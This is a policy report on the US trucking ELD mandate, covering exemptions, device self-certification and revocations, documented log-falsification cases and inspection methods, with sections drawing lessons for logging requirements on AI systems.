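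Others have had to apply for an exemption. In November 2022, FMCSA provisionally renewed one for drivers who serve film and television productions, according to Justia's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, a collection of the agency's notices. The agency rejected a request on behalf of specialised long-distance carriers with revenues under $30 million because the application lacked evidence that safety would be as good without the devices. In February 2026, it asked for comments on an application from the Federation of Professional Truckers, according to CVSA's *Update on Relevant U.S. Regulations*.

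### Old trucks and old engines

The exemption that drew the most attention covers trucks from before model year 2000, whose drivers may still keep paper logs. Connecting an ELD to an older engine could cost as much as $10,000, an industry editor told FreightWaves in *ELD "clarification" will hold down costs for some truckers*. *The cost of pre-2000 ELD regulatory indecision*, published in Overdrive, a magazine for owner-operators, who had the most at stake, quotes a reply from the agency. The agency acknowledged that there were ways to fit the devices but called those methods "typically neither cost-beneficial nor practical".

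The rule's text determines whether a truck needs an ELD by its model year, as shown in the vehicle identification number on its registration. This caused trouble with glider kits, which are new truck bodies that usually carry an older engine. Although the regulation still refers to the registration, FMCSA issued guidance in 2017 that made the engine's age decisive, so a truck built in 2015 around a 1999 engine needs no ELD, according to CCJ's *FMCSA says trucks with older engines exempt from ELD mandate*. Drivers do not have to carry proof of the engine's age, and an inspector who can't tell is supposed to refer the case for investigation.

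By 2022 the agency doubted its original reason for exempting pre-2000 engines. FMCSA asked for comments on whether the rule should cover them in *Electronic Logging Device Revisions* (2022). Fleet Maintenance's *FMCSA seeks comments on ELD revisions* (2022) reported that many of those engines, and most rebuilt ones, have control modules that could take an ELD. Land Line's *ELD exemption for pre-2000 trucks should remain, OOIDA says* reported that OOIDA argued for keeping the exemption. The exemption has survived, and in May 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering* (2026) listed among the administration's achievements for truckers that FMCSA had "affirmed" it.

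Some truckers intended to buy old trucks to avoid the devices. In November 2016, Overdrive asked its readers whether they were in the market for a pre-2000 truck for that reason, and 39% said yes. Another 35% already had one, but only 5% of those had bought it in the year since FMCSA issued the rule. Readers chose whether to answer, and many of them opposed the mandate, so the poll probably overstates interest among truckers generally.

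A database of heavy trucks on the road shows a smaller shift over roughly the same period. Carriers with one to four trucks increased their share of all pre-2000 heavy trucks by 1.4 percentage points, to 42.1%. Overdrive's *Eyes on the prize* treated this as evidence of some movement towards older trucks among the smallest fleets, but their share would also have risen if large fleets had scrapped their old trucks faster. Auction prices for trucks from 1995 to 1999 also fell more slowly than prices for newer ones, though Overdrive's *Older trucks holding value better since ELD announcement* said the rule's effect was hard to gauge.

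All of these figures predate December 2017, when the rule took effect, and nobody seems to have published a later count, so there is no good evidence that carriers moved to older trucks in large numbers once they had to use ELDs. The supply of exempt trucks was also limited. Pre-2000 trucks made up 11.8% of heavy trucks on the road in late 2016 (Dills, 2016, *Is the ELD mandate's pre-2000 exemption simply delaying the inevitable?*), and no factory can make more of them, although rebuilt engines and glider kits can keep an old engine in use long after the truck around it has worn out.

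### The phase-in

FMCSA gave carriers two years between publishing the rule and enforcing it. Carriers that already used an older type of automatic recorder had until 16 December 2019 to replace it, so those that had invested early did not have to buy new devices immediately. Their records were weaker during those two extra years. For example, an older recorder could automatically switch a driver to yard-move status when the truck entered a mapped area, which an ELD may not do. Carriers could also install older recorders shortly before enforcement began and use them for two more years, but there seems to be no count of how many did.

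Enforcement was also light at first. *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) reports that carriers without the devices risked fines from 18 December 2017, but that inspectors did not take their trucks off the road, and violations did not count against their federal safety scores, until 1 April 2018. A driver with a paper log could therefore usually finish the trip during those first 15 weeks or so.

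Miller and colleagues also studied who complied early, using a data company's survey of 3,910 small and medium carriers between September and December 2017. A carrier's size affected how likely it was to have the devices or be installing them, but this effect weakened as the deadline approached. Carriers that operated over a wider area were more likely to comply, and the gap grew over time. The researchers tested the explanation that a carrier with distant trucks has more use for a device that tracks them. The data end in December 2017, so they cannot show whether the holdouts used the 15 weeks to keep cheating or just to finish installing.

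### Putting question two to an AI log

The second of the six questions is what a log records and who must keep one. To answer the first part, a drafter can check whether each entry comes from a signal that the logged party cannot write. In trucking, driving time passes this test, but the driver's identity, rest and the purpose of a trip do not. Similarly, in a compute log, the cloud company's meter would record the chip-hours on a rented cluster, but the customer would describe what the chips were for. If a legal duty depends on that description, the rule needs something like supporting documents to check it.

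The exemption for old trucks will shrink as those trucks wear out, but the short-haul exemption is permanent. An AI rule might exempt models trained before a certain date for much the same reason that FMCSA exempted old trucks, which is that adding logging to an existing system can be expensive. The rule would then face a problem similar to the one glider kits pose in trucking, because a company can build a new product around an old model. Its drafters would need to decide in advance whether the exemption depends on the age of the model or the age of the product.

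## Who checks that the logging device works

An ELD takes its measurements from the truck's engine, but a private company writes the software that turns them into a log. If that software drops an hour of driving, the log is wrong even if the engine data are right. For most of the time the rule has been in effect, the seller was the only company that had to vouch for a device.

### Self-certification

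Makers have been able to certify their own ELDs since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. A maker declared that its device met the technical standard and sent in its documents, and FMCSA added the device to a public register. The agency did not test the device, validate its software or inspect its hardware, the transport lawyer Brandon Wiseman explained in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process* (2025). Carriers had to use a registered device but did not have to show that it met the standard, according to the law firm Amundsen Davis' *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*.

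According to Wiseman, this gave FMCSA the fast-growing market it had hoped for. Makers had 22 months between the register opening and the mandate starting, and independent testing would have used up some of that time. They could still pay for a test. Before the mandate, the PIT Group, a testing organisation, offered to verify devices, and its director told Heavy Duty Trucking that suppliers who came to it would stand out in the market. Voluntary testing may have helped carriers that wanted accurate logs, but it did nothing about makers who chose not to be tested.

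Self-certification also left security to the manufacturers. The FBI, in *Electronic Logging Device Cybersecurity and Best Practices* (2020), warned that the mandate contained no cybersecurity requirements for manufacturers, even though the devices connect truck systems that had previously been separate. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade group, relayed findings (NMFTA, 2022) by the security firm IOActive, which had examined devices that shipped with debugging tools switched on and communicated without encryption. IOActive also noticed that the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here" was still in the quality assurance section of FMCSA's published test plan.

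Many devices also had ordinary faults. According to Wiseman, some recorded changes of duty status incorrectly, some regularly failed when transferring data, and others allowed improper edits. In *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (Bulk Transporter, 2025), a safety consultant said audits had found devices that did not report data such as engine hours or odometer readings. Independent testing could probably have caught faults like these before anyone bought the devices, but under self-certification carriers discovered them after installing the devices across their fleets.

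Dishonest device makers are a harder problem because their customers are the carriers whose hours the devices record. A carrier that obeys the limits on hours wants an accurate recorder, but one that breaks them has a reason to buy a recorder that omits hours, and some makers have allegedly edited logs at carriers' request. Competition between makers therefore does not reliably remove bad devices from the market.

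### One device under many names

FMCSA can revoke a device's registration if it does not meet the standard, but for years a maker could apply again under a new name. In FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* (2025), Zach Meiborg, who runs a trucking company in Illinois, said that such makers "copy and paste the code" and are soon back in business. Meiborg has an interest in the matter because he competes with carriers that cheat, but an inspection specialist at CVSA, the alliance that trains roadside inspectors, also said in Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* that revoked vendors "frequently start the process over under a new name". FMCSA gave re-registration as a reason for changing the system.

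A maker may not need to apply again, because a near-identical product may already be on the register. In June 2026, Wilkens, NMFTA's director of cybersecurity, reported in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software. NMFTA's chief operating officer, Joe Ohr, later gave much higher figures in *White-labeled and vulnerable*. He said that of about 1,050 registered devices, roughly three-quarters appeared to share hardware and software with other listings, and about 720 might have the same vulnerability.

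White-labelling, or selling one company's product under another's brand, can be legitimate. A firm that builds a good device may prefer to let another company market it. But according to Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research*, Ohr said that some companies had more than 100 identical ELDs on the register, with no likely valid reason.

NMFTA got these figures by using AI to compare the documents that makers had submitted to FMCSA. That is a reasonable way to find lookalikes among a thousand products, but similar paperwork is weaker evidence than a test of the devices. When Ohr spoke to Overdrive, NMFTA was still preparing to release its research on suspicious devices, so outsiders could not check it. He also stressed that 75% of devices does not mean 75% of carriers. FMCSA was still trying to estimate from inspection data how many carriers used the suspicious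 devices.

If NMFTA is right, removing one name from the register may achieve little. Overdrive gives the example of Ontime Logs. A driver using the company's device was in a crash that killed five people in Terrell, Texas, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that he had been on duty for nearly 48 hours. FMCSA revoked the device, but the same company had another on the register.

Ohr wants FMCSA to be able to revoke a whole family of devices at once. The agency has already done something similar when the connection was obvious. In March 2026 it removed 14 devices, at least nine of which came from one provider, Gorilla Fleet Safety, under names such as Patriot ELD and ClearPath ELD, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). Devices registered by separate companies would be much harder to connect unless makers had to disclose whose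 software they used. Ohr proposes requiring a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program.

### Counting the revocations

FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). It removed another 27 between January and early March 2026, and 12 more on 20 May (FMCSA, 2026). These total 77, close to Wilkens's June count of "at least 79" since January 2025. Smaller batches followed over the summer, including ten in July, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes 10 ELDs and gives carriers 60 days to replace devices* (2026).

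On 12 November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off the register, the most it had ever removed at one time. The agency revoked 121 of them, and providers withdrew the other 12 themselves, as Lockridge reported in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (2026). Some outlets reported the lower figure, including FleetOwner in *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

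The counts for 2025 also vary. FreightWaves reported 24 revocations partway through the year, and Gallagher's 38 covers the whole year. Bulk Transporter counted 62 new entries on the revoked list by 2 December. Bulk Transporter's count is probably higher because the list includes voluntary withdrawals, which are common according to J. J. Keller's *8 total ELDs removed from FMCSA's list* (2026). Withdrawals probably also account for much of the "almost 300" removals since January 2025 reported in AiSeek's *ATA proposes six steps after FMCSA revokes authorization for 133 ELDs* (2026), a digest of reports by FreightWaves and Transport Topics.

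These numbers don't measure how many devices helped drivers cheat. FMCSA may remove a device because the vendor has gone out of business or its website no longer works, and it can reinstate one if the vendor fixes the faults. The rise since 2025 is better evidence of a more active FMCSA than of worse devices.

### What a revocation costs the carrier

Carriers that bought a revoked device have 60 days to replace it. In *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025), FMCSA told carriers to stop using the device, switch to paper logs or logging software, and install a registered device before 1 March. Until the deadline, FMCSA encourages inspectors not to cite drivers for lacking a registered ELD if they record their hours on paper or with logging software. After the deadline, according to CDLLife, inspectors cite drivers still using the device for having no record of duty status and place them out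 of service. For devices FMCSA removed on 12 November, the 60 days end on 11 January 2027.

There seems to be no published estimate of what replacing a device costs a carrier. FMCSA has called the replacements "costly, inconvenient", and some carriers had signed three-year contracts with providers that later lost their registration. Carriers also have to install the new device and train drivers to use it, and their drivers may be back on paper logs in the meantime.

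A carrier that bought a device to cheat may lose less from a revocation, because it can switch to a similar device. In court, drivers have accused Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks, of widespread cheating. According to Overdrive, the carrier changed devices several times as FMCSA kept revoking them. Revocation works poorly as the main check on devices because it comes after the false logs, and much of its cost falls on carriers that had relied on the government's list.

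### Vetting applications and testing devices

On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. Under the new process, the agency first verifies a maker's contact information, technical specifications and pictures of the device. It then compares the application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices and places it in one of four categories: approved, information requested, further review or denied.

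The comparison should stop a maker from resubmitting a revoked device with the same photographs and telephone number. A maker that changed those details might still get through, because FMCSA does not examine the software. Wiseman called the agency's role "procedural rather than technical". The new process also covers only new applications, so it did not by itself affect the thousand or so devices already on the register.

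Canada requires independent testing of logging devices. Its technical standard closely follows the American one, but makers cannot certify their own devices, according to Transport Canada's *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)*. The government set up the system with the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body. Two organisations, FPInnovations and COMDriver Tech, currently test devices. According to Wiseman, they test hardware, software, data integrity and resistance to tampering.

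| | US, 2016 to 2025 | US, since December 2025 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the device | Maker | Maker, after FMCSA screens the application | Accredited testing body |
| Check before listing | Maker's declaration and documents | Documents, images, contact details, comparison with revoked devices | Tests of hardware and software |
| Devices on the register | Over 1,000 in late 2025 | About 1,050 before the November 2026 removals | 113 in late 2025 |

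The shorter Canadian list suggests that testing keeps out weak or duplicate products, but Canada's trucking market is also much smaller and would attract fewer makers anyway. Wiseman notes that testing limits the choice of devices and can raise prices. Ohr told Overdrive that Canada does not have the same trouble with devices reappearing under other names, but he gave no figures.

There appears to be no measurement of whether Canadian logs are false less often than American ones. The two countries would make a good comparison because they have nearly the same requirements for devices and differ mainly in who checks them. But counting roadside violations would not settle the question, because tampered logs "usually look perfect", according to the CVSA specialist. Researchers would need to compare a sample of logs from each country with records that neither the carrier nor the device maker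 controls.

Even a thorough laboratory test covers only the device and software that the maker submits, at the time of the test. The maker could change the software later, or its staff could alter records on the company's servers. In November 2026, FMCSA alleged that carriers could phone a provider's support line to have driving time erased. A tester would have to inspect the provider's office systems as well as its device to find this, and return later to check for changes.

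### ATA's plan and OOIDA's position

ATA, which represents many of the larger carriers, changed its policy in October 2025 to support third-party certification. On 16 November 2026 it published *The Road to ELD Certification*, a report with six recommendations. ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations (Lockridge, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, 2026).

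Under some of the recommendations, FMCSA would pay for a system to accredit outside organisations, which would certify devices, while the agency kept responsibility for technical matters and enforcement. Certification would continue throughout a device's life instead of ending with a single check, and FMCSA would regularly update the technical requirements. According to AiSeek's digest, the other recommendations would help the agency find and act on fraud. Software would screen logs for signs of fraud, such as file numbers out of sequence or distances that no truck could cover, and a person would review whatever it flagged. ATA also wants stronger fraud investigations and would require companies that register devices to have a verified presence in the United States, so that FMCSA and the police could hold them accountable.

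Screening would address a weakness that Canada's tests share, because it examines the logs that devices produce in actual use. It would work best against careless fraud, such as the logs FMCSA found showing trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, but a provider that knew which signs the software checked for could avoid them. The requirement for a presence in the United States would give regulators someone to pursue but would not show whether a device worked.

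ATA's report cites a CVSA analysis in which fleets with tampering violations had a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes. This suggests that devices open to tampering are especially common, or at least caught especially often, in fleets that were already dangerous. It does not show that the tampering caused the extra crashes, because carriers that falsify logs may neglect safety in other ways too.

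CVSA also supports third-party certification and has been seeking legislation that would require FMCSA to set up a certification process. *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating* reports that state trucking association executives asked for independent testing in December 2025. OOIDA, which had fought the mandate in court, joined ATA in backing the November removals, according to Guthrie's *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (2026). OOIDA's position on independent certification is less clear. Owner-operators would probably pay part of the cost of testing through higher device prices, but they would be less likely to buy a device that FMCSA later revoked.

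FMCSA's administrator, Derek Barrs, has promised to end self-certification, but the agency has not yet done so. In 2022 it published a notice requesting comments on the certification process. The government planned to publish a proposed rule in May 2026, according to Lockridge's *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (2025). In November, ATA was still suggesting the 2022 notice as the starting point for a proposed rule.

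### Putting question three to an AI log

The third of the six questions is who tests the recorder before people rely on it, and who tests it again later. In American trucking, manufacturers tested their own devices beforehand, and for several years hardly anyone tested them afterwards.

Many AI logs would be less independent than trucking logs, because the developer of an AI system often writes the logging software too. In trucking, a separate company supplies the logging device, although it depends on carriers for its income. A cloud provider's billing meter is more independent of the developer, but customers will not complain if it undercounts, so a regulator would still want somebody to test it. European AI law raises the same concern by allowing self-assessment for many systems.

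Later tests would matter more for AI than for trucks, because developers update their software often. Certifying every new version would be slow and expensive. A rule could instead require developers to keep the logging code separate from the model, and require a new test only when that code changes. A tester could also make surprise visits, run a known task on the live system and check whether the log recorded it correctly.

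Many AI products will probably also rely on the same few logging tools. That is efficient, but a flaw in one tool could affect hundreds of products, and their names would not show that they share it. A register listing the logging components in each product would let a regulator find every affected product, which FMCSA has struggled to do with electronic logging devices.

The rule would also need to specify what happens when a regulator withdraws approval from a recorder. A trucker can go back to paper for 60 days, but nobody can record by hand the thousands of actions an AI agent takes in a day. Without an approved backup, the regulator would have to choose between shutting down all the products that used the recorder and letting them run without a reliable log.

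## How truck logs are falsified and how inspectors find out

Roadside inspectors cited 58,382 false logs in 2025, making falsification the second most common driver violation (Wiseman 2026, *CVSA's 2026 International Roadcheck Targets ELD Tampering During May 12-14*). Drivers could falsify a paper log by writing down a different time, but anyone who wants to cheat with an ELD has to find a part of the log that the engine does not control. The law firm Arnold & Itkin lists four common methods: misusing the personal-use setting, disconnecting the device, inventing a co-driver, and changing records after the device creates them. Each method exploits a different design choice in the rule.

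### Personal trips and unplugged boxes

The personal-use setting relies on drivers to report their trips honestly. A driver who runs out of hours 50 miles from a warehouse can mark the trip there as personal use, add a note about finding dinner, and have the hour of driving logged as rest.

Inspectors find this fraud fairly easily because the driver has to label the trip as personal. They read ELD files with FMCSA software called eRODS, which a compliance consultant in Overdrive's *'Man v. machine' comes to the roadside* says shows every personal trip at a glance. The inspector can then ask whether the trip makes sense as a personal one. The trade website Carrier Atlas warns drivers that plate readers record trucks at the scales they pass, and that an officer will question a personal trip that crossed three states.

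Unplugging the logging device leaves a jump in the odometer reading, and driving without logging in is recorded as unidentified driving. In both cases the driver gets around the device but can't alter what it has recorded. Published accounts of recent cases rarely mention unplugging, perhaps because drivers who cheat now have better methods.

### The co-driver who isn't there

Two drivers may share a truck, and each has a separate 11-hour driving limit. A carrier can therefore give a lone driver a second set of hours by creating an account for somebody who is not in the truck.

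The best-documented case is in *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a crash near Williamsburg, Virginia. At 1:36 a.m. on 16 December 2022, a truck belonging to Triton Logistics, a carrier with 167 drivers, was travelling at 65 to 70 mph when it ran into the back of a bus travelling at 20 to 25 mph. The truck driver did not brake. Three people on the bus died and 20 were injured.

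The truck's log listed a driver and a co-driver. The driver told police he had dropped off his co-driver at a truck stop just before the crash. Investigators found the supposed co-driver, whom Triton had dismissed eight days earlier, and he said he did not know the driver. Both logging accounts had the same Alabama licence number, and the co-driver's login was the driver's login with two letters added. Investigators combined the hours from both accounts and found that the driver had worked about 75 hours in the week before the crash. He had broken the 11-hour limit three times and the 14-hour limit four times.

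The driver said Triton had told him that when he ran out of hours, he should stop and phone the company's hours-of-service department, whose staff would log him out and log in another driver. Four former Triton drivers described a similar procedure. Triton's hours-of-service manager denied creating extra logins for drivers to use, and its chief executive could not explain the co-driver's account. NTSB concluded that the company had created the fictitious accounts, partly because drivers could not create them themselves.

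The device recorded the truck's movements accurately, and investigators used that data to reconstruct the driver's week. The false name was enough to get around the limits on hours. It may also have made Triton look safer than it was. Before the crash, inspectors had put 2.5% of its drivers out of service, against a national average of 6%, and an inspector who saw the hours split between two drivers would have found nothing wrong with the totals.

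A vendor's staff can also add the ghost co-driver. FreightWaves' *Video shows ‘ghost co-driver’ added to trucker’s ELD to skirt HOS rules* describes a driver who filmed this on a device running software called ELD Rider. He had no driving time left that day and only 12 hours left of his 70-hour limit, so he contacted a company representative in Serbia. He then received an alert that a representative was logging him out to edit his log. Within 15 to 20 minutes, he had a co-driver on his log. When he logged back in, the device showed almost 10 hours of driving time left that day and about 68 hours left of the 70-hour limit.

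The video is good evidence of what happened on that device, although the public has seen only screenshots because the driver feared retaliation. It is less clear who was responsible. The federal register listed LionEight LLC as the software's owner. A lawyer for LionEight TMS, a company at the same address, said that LionEight LLC was a separate business and that Darex Solutions had bought it the previous year. An email to customers announced the name change to Darex and said that management had not changed. FMCSA would not confirm to FreightWaves that it was investigating.

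The head of another vendor, whose device FMCSA had revoked, told FreightWaves that "most, if not all" ELDs could probably be manipulated. He had an incentive to say this because it made his own product look less unusual. But any device that allows team driving has to accept a second login, and the technical standard provides no way to check that a second person is in the cab.

### Changing the records afterwards

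The technical standard's safeguards on edits work only if the vendor's software applies them. Someone with access to the stored records can change them without using the editing screen, and the log may show no sign of the change.

Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network, drivers allege* (2026) reports that about half a dozen former drivers for Extra Mile, the Illinois carrier that changed devices as FMCSA revoked them, have made sworn declarations in an Illinois court. They allege that there was a group chat on the messaging app Telegram where people calling themselves the company's "Log Department" discussed loads and changed drivers' logs.

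One driver swore the company had offered over Telegram to reset his 70-hour count, which legally would have required 34 consecutive hours off duty. Another said his dispatcher had told him to download the app so the company could "fix" his hours. The declarations include screenshots of conversations showing resets. The drivers all say Extra Mile fired them and removed them from the chat in 2024 or 2025.

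The allegations involve two companies with common owners, Phoenix ELD and Log365. FMCSA has removed Phoenix's device from its register, and Log365 never registered one. In May 2025 the court ordered Extra Mile and Phoenix to preserve the hours records and the related Telegram messages. Extra Mile's lawyers replied that Extra Mile could not do so because Phoenix alone controlled the platform. In August they said that the Telegram communications were outsourced to a company in Serbia. A few weeks later, Extra Mile's managing partner testified that he was the Serbian company's sole owner but had no other involvement in it. He said he did not know whether Log365 could have modified or falsified his drivers' logs.

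A representative of Extra Mile's safety department, who said he had not worked there at the time, told Overdrive that departing drivers tell "all kinds of stories" and have no proof. The drivers may hold a grudge because the company dismissed them, and their claims remain allegations, but several people gave similar accounts under oath and supplied screenshots. Whether or not the drivers are right, the company's reply about preserving records is revealing. It told a court that it did not control its logs, although the law makes a carrier responsible for them.

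The evidence about Prime Route Transport, a carrier with 75 trucks, is thinner. Its accuser is a former driver who also says the company skimmed his pay. He supplied a video of what he says is a company representative manipulating a log, and a pay statement showing more than 3,400 miles driven, about $8,700 earned and $630 paid. The company denied wrongdoing in Overdrive's *Prime Route responds to ELD cheating allegations* (2026) and said it handled pay according to the contract, but it did not go into detail about the logs.

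In October 2026, FMCSA and the Illinois State Police watched a driver call an ELD provider and reset his hours, according to a summary in Overdrive's *Electronic Logging Devices*, a running index of its coverage. The driver's fleet had arranged the call as a demonstration. This is better evidence than a dismissed driver's account, but it covers only one provider and doesn't show how many carriers asked for resets.

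Overdrive's *Are inspectors missing an easy way to catch HOS cheats* (2025) reported that some vendors were calling trucking companies to advertise ways to hide violations. In August 2026, the team behind a revoked device told the magazine that demand for such services was "huge".

FMCSA designed the rule mainly to stop drivers from falsifying their logs, as they had done on paper. The rule also gave drivers some protection from their carriers, but it gave the public very little protection from the vendors that run the recorders. Vendors, or carriers working with them, committed the worst frauds. A driver who misuses the personal-use setting hides one trip at a time, and the log still marks that trip as personal use. A vendor can produce false logs that look compliant for a whole fleet every day. If a carrier orders the changes, even a driver who wants an accurate log may be unable to keep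 one.

### Checking the log against other records

The driving and rest in a tampered log can look legal, so inspectors have to look for evidence elsewhere. CVSA's Inspection Bulletin 2026-02, which took effect on 1 April 2026, explains how. The bulletin separates ordinary false logs from tampering, according to *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs* (Lockridge, 2026).

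In one example, the log showed a driver off duty in Tolleson, Arizona, at 9 p.m. on 10 August 2024, but a fuel receipt showed him in Strafford, Missouri, more than 1,300 miles away, the next day. Somebody had shifted the log back by three days, which concealed nearly 21 hours of driving. An inspector who looked only at the totals could have missed this.

In another example, a carrier invented a co-driver by creating a second account in the same driver's name, with one letter changed from upper to lower case and one digit of the licence number altered. CVSA classifies this as tampering too, even though the device may have recorded every mile correctly.

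On 1 April the alliance also made tampering a separate ground for an out-of-service order. The order depends on whether the inspector can "determine approximately when the actual drive and rest periods occurred", as a CVSA specialist put it in Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). If the inspector can, the violation counts as an ordinary false log. A driver within the limits may then continue, and one over them must wait until he can legally drive again.

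If the inspector can't tell when the driver last rested, the driver must stop for 10 consecutive hours. The same specialist gave an example in Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. A fuel receipt and a bill of lading show a driver in Fargo, North Dakota, on 1 January, but his log has him in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that day. The documents prove the log is false but don't show when he last slept. A driver needs 10 hours of rest before starting a new shift, so the order treats him as if he had not rested at all.

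Inspectors also have to decide how many violations to record. In April 2026, Sean Sheridan of the Oregon Department of Transportation asked CVSA for uniform guidance in *Operational Policy 14* (Sheridan, 2026). He proposed recording one violation for each day a document contradicts the log, and none for days when the inspector only suspects falsification. In his example, a log shows a driver resting in Denver while a weigh-station record shows his truck crossing the scale in Ashland, Oregon, 1,334 miles away. Neither the carrier nor the vendor writes the weigh-station record, so it is a better check than a receipt from the driver.

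The log may even change during the inspection. *How inspectors are catching remote ELD cheats* (Dills) describes a Tennessee trooper who stopped a driver whose log showed several 10-hour periods in a sleeper berth, though the truck had none. By the time the trooper had transferred the log to the government system, it looked entirely different. He could not prove a violation because he had not documented the first version. The driver said he did not know how the log had changed.

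When a driver passes a Wisconsin weigh station without stopping, the officers who catch up with him send his log to the government portal as soon as they make contact, then escort him back for the inspection. If somebody changes the log in the meantime, the inspectors still have the version from the stop. This takes almost no effort and deals with one of the hardest frauds to prove, but it works only if the changes are made after the stop.

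### Why Oregon and Arizona caught so many

CVSA made tampering the driver focus of its 2026 Roadcheck, an annual three-day inspection campaign across North America. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* gives the results. They look small beside the numbers that two states had already reported:

| Inspections | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roadcheck, North America | 12 to 14 May | 53,271 driver inspections; 3,184 drivers out of service |
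| Roadcheck, false records | 12 to 14 May | 266 out-of-service violations |
| Roadcheck, ELD tampering | 12 to 14 May | 146 out-of-service orders |
| Oregon, ELD tampering | 1 April to 17 May | 283 drivers out of service |
| Arizona, ELD tampering | 1 April to 19 May | 281 violations in about 115 inspections |

Arizona's 281 violations came from 115 driver inspections, because its inspectors record a separate violation for each falsified day, according to Overdrive's *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*. The Oregon and Roadcheck counts also cover different periods. Oregon's inspectors caught an average of about six drivers a day during seven weeks of ordinary enforcement. That is about an eighth of the roughly 49 tampering orders a day that Roadcheck inspectors issued across the continent during a campaign aimed at this fraud.

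Oregon's transport department would not reveal how it detects falsified logs in Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*, but said it had focused on the problem for more than two years and put training first. Sheridan's request suggests that Oregon inspectors check weigh-station crossings and fuel receipts against the log. The Arizona Department of Public Safety said its troopers compare all the supporting documents and the driver's statements with the log. They also look for signs of fatigue, such as bloodshot eyes, that don't fit a log showing plenty of rest.

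Other states had less success. Overdrive's *Roadcheck* reports that inspectors in New Hampshire described themselves as "behind the curve", and that most at a Vermont weigh station agreed such logs were difficult or impossible to catch. Overdrive's *Get prepped for traffic stops, inspections before CVSA 'Safe Driver' week* notes that Tennessee had still issued only a few tampering violations some weeks after the campaign, although more than 1,000 of its officers are certified to inspect trucks.

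Training and document checks probably explain much of the difference. They may not explain all of it, because neither Oregon nor Arizona gave the total number of inspections behind its count, and long freight routes through the two states may attract more cheats. Inspectors also need time to compare documents, and they have little of it during a campaign. Still, Roadcheck's 146 orders can't be read as a measure of how common tampering is, because a state that learns to look for it finds much more.

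Audits at a carrier's office give inspectors more time and more records, but they can also miss falsified logs. In November 2026, Overdrive reported that an Indiana carrier accused of cheating on its logs had just passed an FMCSA audit. The owner denies the accusations, which have led to a state police investigation.

### Recording who changed the log

Three days after the Williamsburg crash, Triton uploaded its log to FMCSA's system. By then the company had replaced the co-driver's Alabama licence number with a Virginia one. Investigators could see the change because Triton had given them an earlier copy on the day of the crash. They could not find out who had made the change, because the rules require devices to track edits to duty records but not to driver accounts.

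In August 2024, NTSB therefore recommended that FMCSA require ELD providers to create an audit log, meaning a record of changes to the system itself. It would include:

- the date
- the time of each driver login, and who logged the driver in
- the names of anyone who edited the log
- drivers' licence numbers
- changes to the list of active drivers

NTSB reasoned that people would be less willing to make false entries if the system recorded their names with each one. This would work best against a carrier whose office staff invent co-drivers on an honest vendor's system. It would do much less against a dishonest vendor, which would also keep the audit log. To catch the vendor, someone else would need a copy of the records from before they were changed, as the Wisconsin officers have when they send a log to the portal.

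NTSB also told Triton to check its logs against other information, such as payroll. If two people really share a truck, the company should be paying two people for the truck's miles. Triton paid by the mile, so a driver with a fictitious partner would have earned more than one person could earn legally. An auditor could make the same comparison, and a carrier would have to falsify its payroll as well as its logs to avoid being caught.

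Comparing many inspections can reveal a pattern that a single inspection would miss. Federal investigators found the four former Triton drivers through inspectors' notes, which recorded each driver's story of having recently dropped off a co-driver at a truck stop. Each story was plausible on its own. After FMCSA reviewed Triton following the crash, inspectors carried out 211 roadside inspections of its trucks and drivers, and none of their notes mentioned a co-driver.

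### What a cheat stands to lose

The immediate penalty for a tampered log is a 10-hour stop. Whether that deters tampering depends on the chance of getting caught and on how much the extra hours are worth. A hypothetical driver who earns $0.70 a mile, averages 60 mph and hides four hours of driving a day beyond the legal 11 would make an extra $168 a day (4 × 60 × $0.70).

If an inspector catches him, the driver loses about one legal driving day, worth $462 (11 hours × 60 mph × $0.70 per mile). Cheating gains him $168, so it stops paying when his chance of getting caught on a cheating day exceeds $168 / $462, or just over 36%. The true threshold may be higher, because a driver who would have slept for part of the 10 hours off the road anyway loses less than a full day.

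Fines can change the result considerably. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 386* (2026) reproduces the federal penalty schedule as amended in July 2026. Knowingly falsifying a record to hide another violation, such as driving too long, carries a civil penalty of up to $15,846. Breaking the driving limits can bring a separate penalty of up to $4,812 for the driver and $19,246 for the carrier. Exceeding the driving limit by more than three hours, as the driver in the example does, counts as an egregious violation, for which FMCSA may seek the maximum.

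| Penalty if caught | Total cost | Chance of getting caught that makes cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-hour stop only | $462 | 36% |
| Stop and maximum driver's fine for excess driving | $5,274 | 3.2% |
| Stop and maximum fine for falsification | $16,308 | 1.0% |

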